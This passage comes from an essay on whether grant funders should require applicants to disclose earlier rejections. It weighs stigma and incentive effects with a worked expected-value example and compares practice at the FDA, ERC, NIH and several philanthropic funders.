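Many applicants have no email explaining why they were rejected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) says that it gives feedback only to applicants recommended for a grant in its rounds. Applicants it rejects can only guess why, and will naturally choose a harmless reason if they can think of one. Since anyone can claim that a funder was short of money, the claim means little without evidence.

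The other obvious drawback of disclosure is stigma. Grantmakers may mark down projects they know were rejected, as Stelmakh and colleagues' novice reviewers did when told that a paper had been rejected. If every application form asked about rejections, two unlucky decisions could hurt a good project's chances with every later funder.

If applicants had to disclose earlier rejections, they would have a reason to avoid funders who were likely to say no. Suppose a strong applicant has a 40% chance of getting a $40,000 grant from an ordinary funder, so applying is worth $16,000 on average. They could first try a stricter funder, where they have a 5% chance of getting the same amount. If rejections stay private, trying both is worth $17,200. If disclosing the first rejection lowers their chance with the ordinary funder to 30%, trying both is worth only $13,400, so they would do better to skip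 the stricter one. People with unusual or ambitious projects would lose most from this, because they can expect more rejections than people with conventional ones.

### How other fields handle it

Medical research is a close comparison. In the United States, an ethics board must approve most studies on people, and a researcher who dislikes one board's answer may be able to try another. In 1998 the health department's inspector general reported hearing of a few cases in which the second board didn't know about the first. In 2002 the Food and Drug Administration asked for comments on whether to make researchers and companies tell a board about any earlier reviews. It dropped the idea in 2006, after concluding from the comments that shopping for a favorable board either didn't happen or wasn't a big enough problem to justify a rule.

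A later test suggests the agency may have been too relaxed. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that it had sent three boards a plan to test a made-up surgical gel. Two rejected the plan and one approved it. The test can't show whether that board would have decided differently if it had known about the rejections.

The European Research Council, which funds academic research across Europe, limits how soon rejected applicants can reapply. Its 2025 rules barred lead researchers who had received the lowest grade, C, in either of the previous two years, or a B at the first stage the year before. The council can enforce this from its own records without relying on applicants' answers, but the rule doesn't stop researchers from taking the same proposal to another funder.

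The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes almost the opposite approach, telling people that a new round will probably bring different evaluators, who may judge their application differently. When someone asked whether an earlier failure would count against a second application, an LTFF manager replied that the applicant would be at least as likely to succeed as a first-time applicant with the same proposal.

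The running example supports letting people reapply. New evaluators who judge independently have the same effect as a second funder, adding 4.8 strong projects and 3.8 weak ones. Evaluating all 88 rejected applicants again costs $176,000 at $2,000 each, while the extra grants produce a net gain of about $1.8 million. But the European rule shuts out only people with low grades, whose projects are less likely to be strong than the average rejected project. It also reduces the workload for a council that receives thousands of long proposals.

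US federal agencies require researchers to list their "current and pending support", mainly to check for duplicate funding and for people who have promised more time than they have. A pending application drops off the list when the other funder rejects it. The agencies therefore learn a lot about a researcher's other funding, but don't routinely learn which funders have turned the researcher down.

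The National Institutes of Health gives applicants two ways to return with a rejected project. They can resubmit it with a short introduction that responds to the reviewers' criticisms and explains what has changed. Or they can submit the same idea as a new application, which must not mention the earlier reviews or scores. This lets applicants show that they have fixed a clear fault, or start again if they think the reviewers were wrong.

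### Better ways to ask

A funder could ask only whether any previous funder of the work has declined to renew its support. These refusals are the most informative because they usually rest on results. They are also harder to hide, because SFF and many other funders publish their grants, and a new funder can see who supported a project last year and ask why they stopped. Applicants who don't answer will then start to look as if they were refused, as we would expect from Grossman and Milgrom's argument.

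Funders should ask applicants whether another funder has decided against funding their project, not just whether earlier funding has ended. If they ask only about ended funding, former LTFF grantees would have to report that their funder had left, even though it left all its grantees. Funders would also miss projects that have never had a grant, including almost all of those that keep applying with a weak idea.

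A funder could also ask what the earlier funder said and what the applicant has changed since. This gives people who have improved their projects a chance to say so, as the resubmission form at the National Institutes of Health does. The application form should make clear that "they gave no reason" is an acceptable answer. Otherwise applicants who were given no reason will invent one.

Funders could make applicants' accounts of earlier rejections more reliable by stating, in a standard line in every rejection email, whether anyone had read the proposal and whether it fell short or the money ran out. Applicants whose proposals went unread or were turned down for lack of money could then forward the email. This would hurt other applicants, because later funders would suspect that anyone who didn't forward such an email had submitted a weak proposal.

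The funder could also ask about earlier rejections only once it has read the proposal and wants to fund it. With half the applicants new and half on their fourth attempt, it would ask fewer than one in ten. The others would not have to disclose anything to that funder. It would already have formed its own opinion of the proposal, though the answer could still change its decision.

For most small grants, this late question seems the best of the three options, especially if it also asks for the reason and what has changed. It keeps new applicants from being penalised because others don't disclose their rejections, and it adds almost no work. Applicants may still be tempted to lie, but the funder can check the few answers that matter. The funder could also ask for permission to contact earlier funders, as Coefficient Giving lets applicants to its AI governance programme say whether it may share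 their materials.

When a project could do serious harm, asking the applicant about earlier rejections is not enough. A funder that thought the project dangerous may have sent only a polite rejection, so an honest applicant may not know about the concern. The applicant can still list the funders who have already seen the proposal, which is useful because the new funder can then ask them directly.
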